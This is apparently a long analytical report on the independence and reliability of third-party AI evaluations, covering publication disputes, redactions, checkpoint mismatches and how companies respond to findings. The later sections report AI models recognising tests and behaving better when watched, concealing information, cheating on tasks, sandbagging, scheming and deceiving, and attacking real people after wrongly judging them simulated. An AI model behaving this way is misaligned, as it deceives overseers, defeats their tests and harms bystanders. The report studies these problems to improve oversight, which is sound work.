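METR accepts free use of companies' models, a benefit it describes as significant. It uses the models for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Bot Mutiny reports that during METR's autumn work at Anthropic, it used the free tokens mostly to analyse data. A company that withdrew this benefit could therefore disrupt work unrelated to testing its own models.

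METR could use donations to pay for the tokens it now gets free, but donations can't buy access to an unreleased model. METR lists 15 reports on model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. It worked in partnership with the developer on twelve of them, including every report on a closed American model. It produced the other three without any company involvement, and all three covered models from DeepSeek or Qwen, whose weights anyone can download.

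This dependence doesn't seem to have made METR uncritical. In May, METR (2026) published an unfavourable verdict on an Anthropic report even though Anthropic could veto the review, and Anthropic later gave it more access. This is decent evidence that Anthropic can tolerate criticism, but weaker evidence of what METR might have written without this dependence. METR has acknowledged that it left some unflattering, weakly supported claims out of its Frontier Risk Report, partly to preserve working relationships.

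Evaluators can also depend on one another. METR's donors include the British AI Security Institute, and METR earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. If METR and the British institute agree about a model, their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than two fully separate opinions would be. This overlap probably matters much less than the evaluators' shared dependence on developers for access, but evaluators should still disclose it in a conflict-of-interest statement.

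### The dispute over publication

Reuters reported on 13 October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, although their public position had been more generous. The companies feared that embedded staff would take trade secrets to rivals.

Until at least 5 October, both wanted strict control, according to Stan's summary of the report. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on. The two companies gave Reuters different replies:

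- Anthropic said the account did not fit all of its work. Evaluators it had worked with before decided their own methods, findings and publications. Newer firms needed its approval for their reports until they were familiar with its models.
- OpenAI said it was not seeking a veto over entire reports. Its usual practice was to take out confidential details, and it left evaluators free to disclose any large cuts.

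Anthropic's rule for newcomers has a sensible purpose, because a firm that misunderstands a model could publish a serious mistake or a dangerous detail. But the rule gives the company the most control over the evaluators with the least experience of resisting it. Faculty may be one of them, since it had only just started. A fixed end date would show that the rule was meant as a training period and not as a permanent veto.

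OpenAI's reply is hard to reconcile with its 2025 contract terms, which allowed evaluators to publish only with its written approval. The company may have relaxed those terms since, or it may distinguish between checking a report for confidential information and approving its conclusions. That distinction matters in principle, but an evaluator that needs approval may not find out in time which kind of objection is delaying its report.

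Companies and evaluators also discussed ways to prevent leaks. One was to have the developer's employees watch the embedded team. That might protect trade secrets, but staff would probably speak less frankly in an interview with a colleague in the room. Another was to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at a competitor at the same time. A large evaluator could manage a ban on individuals, but a ban on whole organisations would shrink an already small field and make it difficult to repeat studies like METR's Frontier Risk Report, which compared four companies.

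The hardest cases involve facts that are both trade secrets and evidence of risk, because no contract can keep a fact secret and also let readers check it. For example, the amount of computing power used in a training run could help a competitor and also explain why a model is more capable than expected. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap had led to arguments and redactions.

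Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that METR had begun work with employee-like access and would publish its results. Six METR staff received company equipment and a workspace. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). It can still require some redactions, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

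On 5 November, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models might have crossed an early warning threshold. Amodei's promise therefore held for METR's conclusions but not for the evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted from METR's accompanying study of how fast the company's research was speeding up.

Earlier redactions had been easier to accept. In its first review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) found the company's redactions justified on balance. Lucas Sato of METR said that its 2025 report on GPT-5 left out details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI, but that none of this affected the conclusions. METR had much less access in both cases, and companies will probably redact more as evaluators see more of what the companies consider secret.

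### What an edited report is worth

The earlier example of 1,000 models shows why control over publication matters. In it, 40 of the 760 favourable reports and 160 of the 240 unfavourable ones were about dangerous models, so a model with a favourable report had about a 5% chance of being dangerous.

Now suppose that developers edit half of the unfavourable reports until they look favourable, and that their choice of which to edit doesn't depend on whether the model is dangerous. This adds 120 reports to the favourable pile, 80 of them about dangerous models. The pile now holds 880 reports, 120 of them about dangerous models. A model with a favourable report therefore has about a 14% chance of being dangerous (120/880) instead of 5%.

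The tests are as accurate as before, so a reader who knows only their accuracy would still put the chance at 5%, when it is almost three times as high. If developers edited every unfavourable report, all 1,000 would look favourable, and reading one would leave the reader's estimate at the original 20%.

Disclosing redactions can repair some of the damage. If every edited report has to carry a notice that the developer made significant cuts, and no other report carries one, readers can set those 120 aside. A favourable report without a notice then leaves about a 5% chance again.

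Developers also redact genuine reports to protect trade secrets. If half of the 760 genuine favourable reports carried the same notice, 500 reports would have one, and 100 of those would concern dangerous models. The chance that a model with a favourable report and a notice was dangerous would then be 20%, the same as with no report. The notice would be much more useful if it distinguished cuts that affected the conclusions from cuts that did not. METR secured the right to disclose this in its autumn agreement.

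### Spouses, former colleagues and effective altruists

Evaluators can have personal ties to AI companies even when a contract settles who pays for an evaluation and who publishes the results. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. The article also reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR.

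METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. SE Gyges, who quotes this disclosure, thinks it understates the problem. Gyges argues that accountants would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing, and that by this standard METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

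Critics also object to evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its members consider advanced AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity. According to Curi, some White House officials and AI executives think the established safety groups are too close to the leading companies.

Friendship with a developer's staff might lead an evaluator to play down a danger, while a prior belief that AI is likely to be catastrophic might lead it to exaggerate one. These biases may not cancel out, because an evaluator could trust a friend's account of the company's safeguards and still overstate what the model can do.

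METR told Curi that it takes no funding from the leading AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. The second reply addresses a possible conflict during that investigation, but not what should happen the next time METR investigates OpenAI. The investigator could step aside. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports, so readers should be able to see what it decides.

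AI companies and safety officials defend evaluators' ties to developers on the grounds that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at a leading developer are well suited to judging what its models can do. This is a good reason not to ban former employees, but a weaker one for letting people assess their friends or the project they have just left. A waiting period of a year or two would do the field relatively little harm.

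Evaluators from outside this community also have conflicts of interest. Consultancies and contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems for clients, but they may also sell services to developers or depend on government contracts. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Rivals would have little reason to be lenient, but they would have an incentive to exaggerate flaws or learn how the model works.

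If an evaluator publishes its tests and transcripts, readers who distrust its motives can check its reasoning. They therefore don't need evaluators with no opinions, who would be hard to find. An evaluator's ties to the developer matter more when the evidence is secret, because readers then have little besides the evaluator's character to judge by.

### Pressure on government evaluators

Government evaluators don't need developers' money, and governments can give them legal powers that a nonprofit lacks. But these evaluators answer to politicians who may want a company to succeed or may be in a dispute with it.

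PBS News described CAISI, formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, as reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. This is not necessarily improper, since a president's staff have good reason to want early warning of a dangerous model. But Congress and the public can examine an informal arrangement less easily than a written order, and it may be unclear whether the White House is receiving results or influencing them.

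No public evidence shows that White House staff changed a CAISSI result, but outsiders would struggle to detect such a change because the centre had reportedly stopped publishing its research. The government had also acted against one developer in June, when two Anthropic models were suspended. Other developers may therefore hesitate to dispute a CAISSI finding, even if it is wrong.

Evaluators in other countries could also face pressure. Developers have reportedly been asked to let American agencies test new models before Britain does. Testing in this order is defensible, since most of the companies are American and an American agency might want to remove classified information about weapons before a foreign government sees a model's answers.

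The disadvantage to Britain would depend mainly on time. UK AISI needs several weeks for its most thorough tests. If developers kept the same release dates and the Americans went first, the British would have to drop some of those tests or finish them after launch. They might also receive a version the developer had already changed in response to American findings, which would be good for safety but make the two governments' results harder to compare.

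A second government's test is valuable partly because the first government cannot control it. If the US government wanted to protect a favoured company, a critical British report would make that harder. Britain has its own interests too, since it wants AI companies to invest there. But the two governments are unlikely to want the same result every time, so parallel tests would protect the public better than either country's tests alone.

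### A clearinghouse for evaluators

A proposal published in September 2026 would take the choice of evaluator away from developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, asks for a federal body that would do four things:

- oversee the firms that audit AI;
- accredit auditors who meet minimum standards;
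- collect fees from companies that opt in, to finance the auditors;
- act as a neutral intermediary that assigns auditors to audits.

The memo compares AI with cars, toys, aircraft and medicines, whose makers cannot simply certify their own products. It says that AI safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own tests or on testers they have selected. This is slightly exaggerated, because governments and METR have done some testing on their own initiative, but it is true of most tests before release, for which developers usually decide who gets access.

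Neutral assignment and shared funding resemble the first two parts of the Gujarat system. An auditor would no longer have to please one developer to get its next job. To follow the Gujarat trial more closely, the clearinghouse would also need to fund repeat tests on a random sample of models and pay auditors more when their results were close to those of the repeat tests.

The plan's main weakness is that companies choose whether to pay the fee. In Gujarat, plants could not escape the audit by leaving the scheme, but an AI company that disliked its first report could stop paying, and one with something to hide might never join. Congress could make participation compulsory for the most capable models, or government departments could buy only from companies that take part. Failing that, the clearinghouse could require members to commit for several years and announce when one leaves.

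Assigning evaluators may also achieve less than assigning pollution auditors, because there are so few specialists. If only two organisations can competently test a model for dangerous virology skills, and one has a conflict of interest, the clearinghouse can only assign the other. At first, it might do more good by funding new evaluators to hire staff and build tests. Accreditation standards would have to be within reach of these newcomers, since strict early standards could protect the few organisations that already have access from competition.

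The memo leaves the work to private auditors partly on the grounds that recent Supreme Court decisions will likely weaken the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse would itself be a federal body, so a White House that can pressure CAISSI could presumably also pressure the officials who accredit and assign auditors. A public lottery among qualified auditors would remove much of the officials' discretion over assignments, and anyone could check the draw, but officials would still decide which auditors were eligible.

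## Did the test measure the model that was released?

A test result can be accurate and still mislead people about the product, even if the auditor was picked by public lottery, has no ties to the developer and had observers watching every run. The developer might release a different system from the one tested. The auditor might fail to bring out an ability the model has. The model might also detect the test and behave differently than it would in use.

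### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

LMArena is a website where people put a question to two unnamed AI models and vote for the better answer. It uses the votes to give each model a rating, similar to a chess rating. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights anyone can download, and advertised an LMArena rating of 1417, then the second highest. But Meta had earned this rating with an "experimental chat version" that it had not released. It disclosed this in its announcement, but the disclosure was easy to miss.

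People who compared the two versions found that the one on LMArena wrote longer answers with far more emojis. LMArena changed its rules in response and said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. The downloadable version ranked around 32nd when LMArena added it to the leaderboard.

The voters were real and didn't know which models they were judging. An observer could have watched every vote without finding the problem, which was Meta's choice of which model to enter.

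Meta had also tried many other versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private variants from Meta in the months before Llama 4 came out. Its analysis of about two million LMArena comparisons of 243 models found that a few companies could test unreleased variants privately and publish only the scores they liked.

Choosing the best of 27 scores inflates a rating even if the variants are all equally good. If chance alone moves each rating with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of the 27 will, on average, score about 20 points above its true level. LMArena disputed the study, saying that it contained factual errors and that any developer could submit variants. Even if every developer could, readers would still need to know how many variants each had tried. New votes on the chosen variant would gradually remove the luck from its rating, but not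 the benefit of customising it for the voters.

### GPT-5.5's final safeguards

Developers can also change a system after a test for good reasons. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop their bypass of the model's safeguards. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. UK AISI would normally have attacked the new version too, but the version it received had a configuration problem, so it could not verify that the final safeguards worked before OpenAI released the model on 23 April 2026.

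OpenAI also had evidence from separate campaigns that outside testers had run against the safeguards. The launch version blocked every serious hacking bypass that OpenAI had verified from those campaigns. This shows that OpenAI had dealt with the attacks it knew about, but it is weaker evidence about what the UK institute's experts would have found with another six hours.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. It acknowledged that the new safeguards might be sound, and that OpenAI also monitors requests and bans suspicious accounts. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the problem, since readers might otherwise have assumed the institute had approved the final version. But nothing required the company to delay the launch until the institute could repeat its test.

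The system card is also vague about which model the outsiders tested. OpenAI gave UK AISI and the American testing centre a "representative launch checkpoint", and Apollo Research a representative checkpoint of the final model. These may have been almost identical to the released model, but OpenAI does not explain in the card how it decided they were representative. OpenAI generally applied GPT-5.5's safety results to GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses the same underlying model but makes several attempts at a problem in parallel. It tested Pro separately only where it thought the extra computing could change the risk.

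Two checkpoints with the same name can differ a lot. One of UK AISI's simulated networks requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. When OpenAI published the GPT-5.5 card, no model had completed that attack in more than 3 of 10 attempts. A later checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10, The Decoder reported, and became the first model to complete both of the institute's networks. A reader who knows only that the institute tested "Mythos Preview" can't tell which checkpoint a result describes.

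### Linking the tested model to the released one

The most exact way to link the tested model to the released one is to compare hashes of their weights, which attestations from the test environment and the public service could supply. A match would prove that the weights are the same, but a mismatch would be harder to interpret, because developers often round a model's weights before release to make it cheaper to run. Rounding changes the hash even if it barely affects the model's abilities. The hash also covers only the files that someone chose to include. A hash of the weights could not have settled the question about GPT-5.5, which concerned the safeguards around the model.

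A statistical signature is less exact but covers more of the system. A language model picks each word partly at random, so its answers to a fixed set of prompts follow a characteristic distribution. An evaluator can record many answers during the test, put the same prompts to the public model after launch, and compare the two sets. Suppose the tested checkpoint answers "yes" to a borderline question in 600 of 1,000 tries, and the public model does so in 500. Two copies of the same model would almost never differ by that much by chance. With access to log-probabilities, the evaluator would need far fewer tries.

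*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used this kind of comparison to check companies that offer Meta's Llama models as an online service. Eleven of the 31 services tested gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had published. A similar comparison would have quickly exposed Meta's substitution on LMArena, because the two versions of Maverick had such different styles.

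A signature responds to changes in the weights, system prompt, settings and filters. This helps someone who cares about the product as a whole, but the evaluator may not be able to tell which part changed or whether the change matters. A signature can also miss a change that affects only rare requests, such as one that alters the model's behavior only after a secret phrase. An evaluator under OpenAI's standard contract would need permission to publish the comparison.

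Safeguards are simpler to check. On launch day, the evaluator can repeat its earlier attacks, this time against the public service. This is too late to inform the release decision, but it would show within hours whether the developer had switched on the protections it described. The evaluator would have to keep repeating the check to catch later changes, which Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift.

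### Why a low score is only a lower bound

Even when an evaluator tests the system that was released, more time, better tools or a larger computing budget might raise the score. As with public demonstrations, a failure therefore doesn't rule out an ability, though a success does show one. This makes a capability score a lower bound, provided that the model didn't cheat or remember leaked answers and the evaluator made enough attempts to rule out luck.

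The number of attempts alone can change a model's measured success rate considerably. On UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 had a success rate of about 67% with one attempt per task and about 90% when it had five attempts and needed only one success. The one-attempt figure is more relevant when a single failure would set off an alarm, but it understates the threat from an attacker who can keep trying.

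GPT-5.5 solved 7 of Irregular's 11 long hacking scenarios at least once, but its average success rate across them was 26%. GPT-5.4 had solved 5, with an average of 9%. Either figure for GPT-5.5 would be an honest summary, but a company could quote the 7 out of 11 to advertise the model's skill or the 26% to play down the danger.

GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in only 1 of 10 attempts, so an evaluator could easily have seen no successes and reported that the model could not do it.

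Scores also depend on the computing budget. GPT-5.5's scores were still rising at UK AISI's limits of 50 million tokens per attempt on shorter tasks and 100 million on simulated networks, so the institute knew that the scores understated what the model could do, but not by how much. Publishing scores at several budgets would help readers more than a single figure, because they could see whether scores had stopped rising.

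The length of a test limits what evaluators can discover as well as how long the model can work. If UK AISI's experts had stopped after five hours instead of six, they could have truthfully reported finding no way past GPT-5.5's safeguards. After a launch, thousands of people can work on the same problem for months.

Developers sometimes have to treat a model's failure as evidence that it lacks a capability. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 source code, a research harness and a large computing budget, and had it spend days at a time looking for flaws in widely used, well-defended software. The model found promising flaws but did not turn any into a complete working attack. OpenAI counted this as evidence against placing the model in its "Critical" category for hacking. That seems reasonable, because the model had far more help than in an ordinary benchmark. But OpenAI thought the model's main weakness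 was judging which leads to pursue, and a skilled human or a better harness might supply some of that judgement.

Scores can also overstate real-world danger. UK AISI's simulated networks had no active defences, and the model started with network access. GPT-5.5's success there was evidence that it could attack a small, poorly defended company, but much weaker evidence that it could attack a bank. A score is a lower bound on the model's capability only for the task the evaluator set, and extending it to harder conditions requires a separate argument.

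### Trading access for data and computing power

An evaluator that can't get everything it wants needs to know which resource would help most. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this by training small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied how much of a model's internals the probe could see, how many queries it could make, and how large the probe was. For each combination, they trained the probe and measured how well it did on examples it hadn't seen, repeating this 64 times to separate real effects from luck.

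The probes had three jobs, and each depended on a different mix of resources.

The first task was to estimate how differently each of 1,650 small models, trained by the researchers, treated two groups of people. Extra queries and larger probes helped much more than access to the models' internals. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The difference in treatment is visible in the models' answers, so an auditor mainly needs enough of them.

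The results for detecting manipulation were nearly the opposite. In this test, a dishonest developer took the auditor's query but returned the model's response to a different input. Probes given only the final yes-or-no answer did no better than guessing, however many queries they made. Access to the raw score behind the answer helped, as did access to the model's first and last internal layers. Making more than about 100 queries per model added little. This suggests that a dishonest developer may be hard to catch from outputs alone, though the study tested swapped inputs, not swapped models.

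In the last task, the probes tried to detect lies told by four language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. Goyal and colleagues scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts but no access to the models' internals, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and access to the internal layer nearest the output. With 3,000 transcripts and access to that layer, they reached 0.98. Access to deeper layers added very little for most of the models.

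These good results did not carry over well to new kinds of lies. The best-equipped probes scored 0.99 on the kind they were trained on, in which an instruction told the model to deceive, but averaged only 0.67 on others. Some probes did no better than guessing when a model lied by giving a different answer under pressure than it gave in neutral conditions. Extra data often made these results worse, and extra access sometimes did too. The probes had probably learned features of the training examples that had little to do with lying in general.

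Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules for audits should specify access, data and computing power together, based on what the auditor is trying to find out. Charnock and colleagues' three levels specify access, information and time, but no computing budget. Goyal and colleagues provide limited evidence for a general rate at which computing power can substitute for access. Their study covers three tasks, two of which used tiny models, and none tests a dangerous capability. They also use "compute" to mean the size of the auditor's probe, whereas in a hacking test it usually means how long the model can work. UK AISI therefore can't use the study to work out how many more tokens would make up for a missing helpful-only version.

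Some kinds of access have no substitute. Goyal and colleagues note that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent six days at OpenAI's offices but could not query the main model involved. More computing power would not have let them test how that model behaved.

### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness has become common enough to affect most tests of how a model tends to behave. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned in December that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of cases in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

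Other measurements give much lower figures, largely because they count different things. Apollo Research found at least moderate written signs that the model suspected an alignment test in 22.1% of GPT-5.5's samples. Among earlier models, which Apollo had also tested before their release, the rate was 17.3% for GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for GPT-5.3 Codex. Anthropic used a stricter definition for Mythos 5.2, examining the model's internal activity and counting only transcripts in which awareness of a test appeared to shape a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts met this definition, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

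A model can consider the possibility of a test, dismiss it and carry on as usual, so the 96% figure is not evidence that the model behaved differently in 96% of cases. Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much awareness of being tested changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. Readers need that estimate to decide how much to discount the results.

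### Tests of behaviour

The best way to measure how recognizing a test affects a model's behavior is to alter that recognition and see whether the behavior changes. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes two such experiments on OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed passages about being tested from the model's reasoning, the rate of covert actions, such as concealing important information from a user, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

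A simpler experiment suggests that a newer model is more sensitive to being told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat, and it took the shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the previous model, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and describes it as very tentative, and the result may not hold for other tasks or other wording.

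If a model behaves better on tasks it classifies as tests, evaluators will underestimate how often it misbehaves in use. Suppose a model cheats on 20% of the tasks it classifies as real and 5% of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 96% of an evaluator's tasks as tests but only 10% of customers' tasks, it will cheat on 5.6% of the evaluator's tasks and 18.5% of the customers'.

Evaluators can't solve this by discarding every run in which the model mentions a test. If it does so in 96% of runs, only 40 of 1,000 would remain. Even if the model never misbehaved in those 40, its true rate of misbehaviour could be as high as 7%. The remaining runs might also involve unusual tasks, or the model might have suspected a test without writing it down.

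A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. In a UK AISI hacking test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, through software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, without a valid basis, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

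The researchers therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation. This is sensible, because a model that wrongly decides a situation is fake can do real damage. Good behaviour should count for less, since the model may have behaved well only because it expected to be checked.

More realistic tests can reduce the problem. AISI built a test environment that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Models considered the possibility of a test much less often there than in Petri, the open-source Anthropic tool it was based on. OpenAI went further with GPT-5.5. It started from records of its own staff's work with coding agents, had the new model take over partway through, and simulated the responses of outside tools. Another model, asked to pick the real record from a pair, chose correctly only 52.5% of the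 time, barely better than chance. However, GPT-5.5 might notice things the other model missed, and few outside evaluators have access to a company's internal records.

### Tests of capability

When the evaluator wants to know what a model can do, it matters much less whether the model recognises the test. A mathematics exam still measures students' ability even though they know they are being tested. Likewise, a model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can do so, whether or not it suspected a test.

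Awareness of being tested matters here mainly if it leads the model to sandbag, or fail on purpose. A sandbagging model could appear to lack a dangerous skill, and the evaluator might conclude that the task was too hard for it. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, says UK AISI reported in December 2025 that models could sandbag when prompted to, but that it had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously.

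Apollo Research looked for sandbagging in GPT-5.5 by giving the model reasons to do badly. On one test, the model had an incentive to score below 50% but still answered 99.6% of questions correctly. GPT-5.5 was also the first OpenAI model that never sandbagged on one group of Apollo's tasks. But on the test with the 50% threshold, the model showed at least moderate awareness that it was in an alignment test in 52% of samples with the incentive and in none without it. In some samples, it identified the test as one for sandbagging.

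A sandbagging test offers limited reassurance because it looks at what a model chooses to do, so it has the same weakness as other tests of behaviour. The model might have answered honestly because it recognised the trap, and might still hide a skill in a hacking test with no obvious incentive to underperform. There is no evidence that GPT-5.5 did this. To check for it, evaluators can train the model further on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps, or look for odd patterns, such as failing easy questions while solving hard ones.

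### Apollo Research's case for white-box access

In a May 2026 article, Apollo Research and AVERI, an institute that promotes audits of AI companies, argue that evaluators can no longer rely on black-box tests for loss of control, in which AI systems operate beyond anyone's control and people could regain it only at extreme cost, if at all. A model that can both deceive people and recognise a test might appear harmless until it is released.

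Evaluators now mostly detect awareness by reading a model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without writing about it. Anthropic looked for signs of awareness in the internal activity of Mythos Preview and found unwritten awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written awareness. An evaluator with only the text would have missed most of these cases.

Apollo therefore asks for several kinds of access:

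- the model's full, unedited reasoning;
- the ability to train it further;
- a version with fewer safeguards;
- its activations;
- any tool the developer has built to suppress the model's awareness of a test.

The last item refers to steering, in which researchers find a pattern of activity inside the model associated with recognising a test, then reduce it while the model works. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have equivalent access whenever a developer's own evaluators have used such a method. This seems fair, because outsiders can't properly check a result with weaker tools than the developer used to produce it.

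The argument is strong when applied to tests of behaviour, especially tests that find nothing wrong. Apollo goes further and says evaluators must assume that a model's awareness of being tested materially affects the results of any black-box evaluation. That is too broad, since such awareness doesn't undermine a successful break-in. Apollo also earns its income from evaluations that would benefit from deeper access, but the experiments it cites support the argument regardless.

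White-box methods also have limits. Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors did poorly on unfamiliar lies, and a detector for test awareness could likewise fail on a new model or an unfamiliar kind of test. Steering may suppress one sign of awareness but leave others, or disturb the model in unrelated ways. If a steered model misbehaves more, researchers need to compare it with models steered in unrelated directions to find out why. If it behaves just as well as before, the steering may have failed.

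Apollo suggests using protected, isolated environments to limit the security risks of sharing activations, but leaves the technical details to future research. Developers could start with o3-style experiments, for which testers must be able to edit a model's written reasoning but don't need to see its activations.

### Which disclosures would reveal each failure

Most of these failures leave evidence that a developer or evaluator could publish.

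| Failure | Disclosure that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The developer entered a special version | Hashes of the tested and released weights, or answers from both to the same prompts |
| The developer chose the best of many variants | The number of variants it tested and all their scores |
| The safeguards changed after the test | The date of the last change, and which attacks the evaluator repeated afterwards |
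| The budget was too small | Scores at several budgets, with the number of attempts and the tools |
| Refusals looked like inability | The number of refusals, and results from a helpful-only version |
| The model wrote that it suspected a test | The share of such runs, with results reported separately for them |
| The model suspected a test but didn't write it down | Measurements of its internal activity, and results with awareness suppressed |

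The last disclosure would reveal the failure only sometimes, because it depends on methods that are still unreliable. The others mostly require records that a careful tester would keep anyway. A developer could publish nearly all of them without exposing its weights or the evaluator's questions.

No disclosure would reveal an ability that neither the developer nor the evaluator has managed to bring out. Even if they published every transcript, readers would see only failed attempts. Disclosure also wouldn't reveal that a model had recognised a test if this left no trace in its reasoning and current tools couldn't detect it, or that a model misbehaves only in circumstances that nobody thought to simulate.

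## Do published evaluations change decisions and trust?

An honest, accurate, public evaluation can still make no difference if the developer releases the same model on the same day as it would have otherwise, and few people outside the field hear about the result. One large study has examined how companies respond to outside findings. The evidence on public trust is much more limited and mostly concerns other products.

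### How often companies respond

For the Belfer Center's study, released in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers kept 211 adverse findings that rested on tests of an identifiable model or developer and described a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's predefined criteria for significant risk.

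For each of the 179 findings, the authors looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly credited the finding. The authors found no such response to 154 of the findings (86%). Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings (19%) in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action.

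Companies may have acted on some of the 154 findings (86%) that the study counted as having no response. A company that quietly retrained its model, or added a safeguard without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Companies have some reason to keep quiet, since announcing a fix also draws attention to the flaw. On this evidence, the share of the 179 findings that led to a specific mitigation could be anywhere from 14% to 100%. The study also could not count problems that an evaluator reported privately and the developer fixed before anyone published them.

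A documented response is not proof of success either. The new safeguard may not have worked, or the company may have planned it anyway.

The study is much better evidence about what outsiders can know. Someone who reads about a serious flaw in a model usually can't find out whether the version now on sale still has it. The study compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up could make companies act more consistently. A simple version would require a developer to answer each significant finding in writing by a fixed date, stating what it changed or why it changed nothing. OpenAI did something similar for gpt-oss when it published which recommendations it had adopted and which it had declined.

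### Launches that changed and launches that did not

A few launches are better documented. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo Research had tested an early version and found that it schemed and deceived people at high rates. Apollo advised against releasing that version, either publicly or within the company. Anthropic worked on the underlying problem and released a later version. But it had already seen similar behaviour in its own tests, so it might have made the same changes without Apollo.

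The UK institute's bypass of GPT-5.5's safeguards more clearly led to changes in the product, but OpenAI launched the model before the institute could verify them.

Testing has also delayed a launch. *AISN #77*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the American government wanted time to assess its capabilities. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July. The delay was to allow time for testing, so it does not show that a bad result would have stopped the release.

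Findings that changed nothing are harder to document, because companies rarely explain a decision to go ahead as planned. SecureBio tested two GPT-5.5 checkpoints between 2 and 9 April 2026, with the service's filter for biological content switched off. On tests of expert knowledge, the model outscored every human expert and was the best or among the best of the models compared. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 two weeks later. It could reasonably have relied on its safeguards to deal with the danger, since SecureBio had tested the model without one of them, so the release is not evidence that OpenAI ignored the results. Readers would need OpenAI's reasons as well as SecureBio's scores to judge whether the decision was right.

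### The STREAM standard

Published results can influence outsiders' decisions only if the reports contain enough detail to interpret them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version has 28 criteria in six groups:

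- the threat: which danger the test concerns, and what result would rule it in or out;
- the test itself: how many questions it has, and who or what marks the answers;
- elicitation: the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and the techniques for bringing out its best performance;
- performance: typical scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs;
- a baseline: how human experts did, or another useful comparison;
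- interpretation: the overall conclusion, what would overturn it, and how long staff had to consider the results before deployment.

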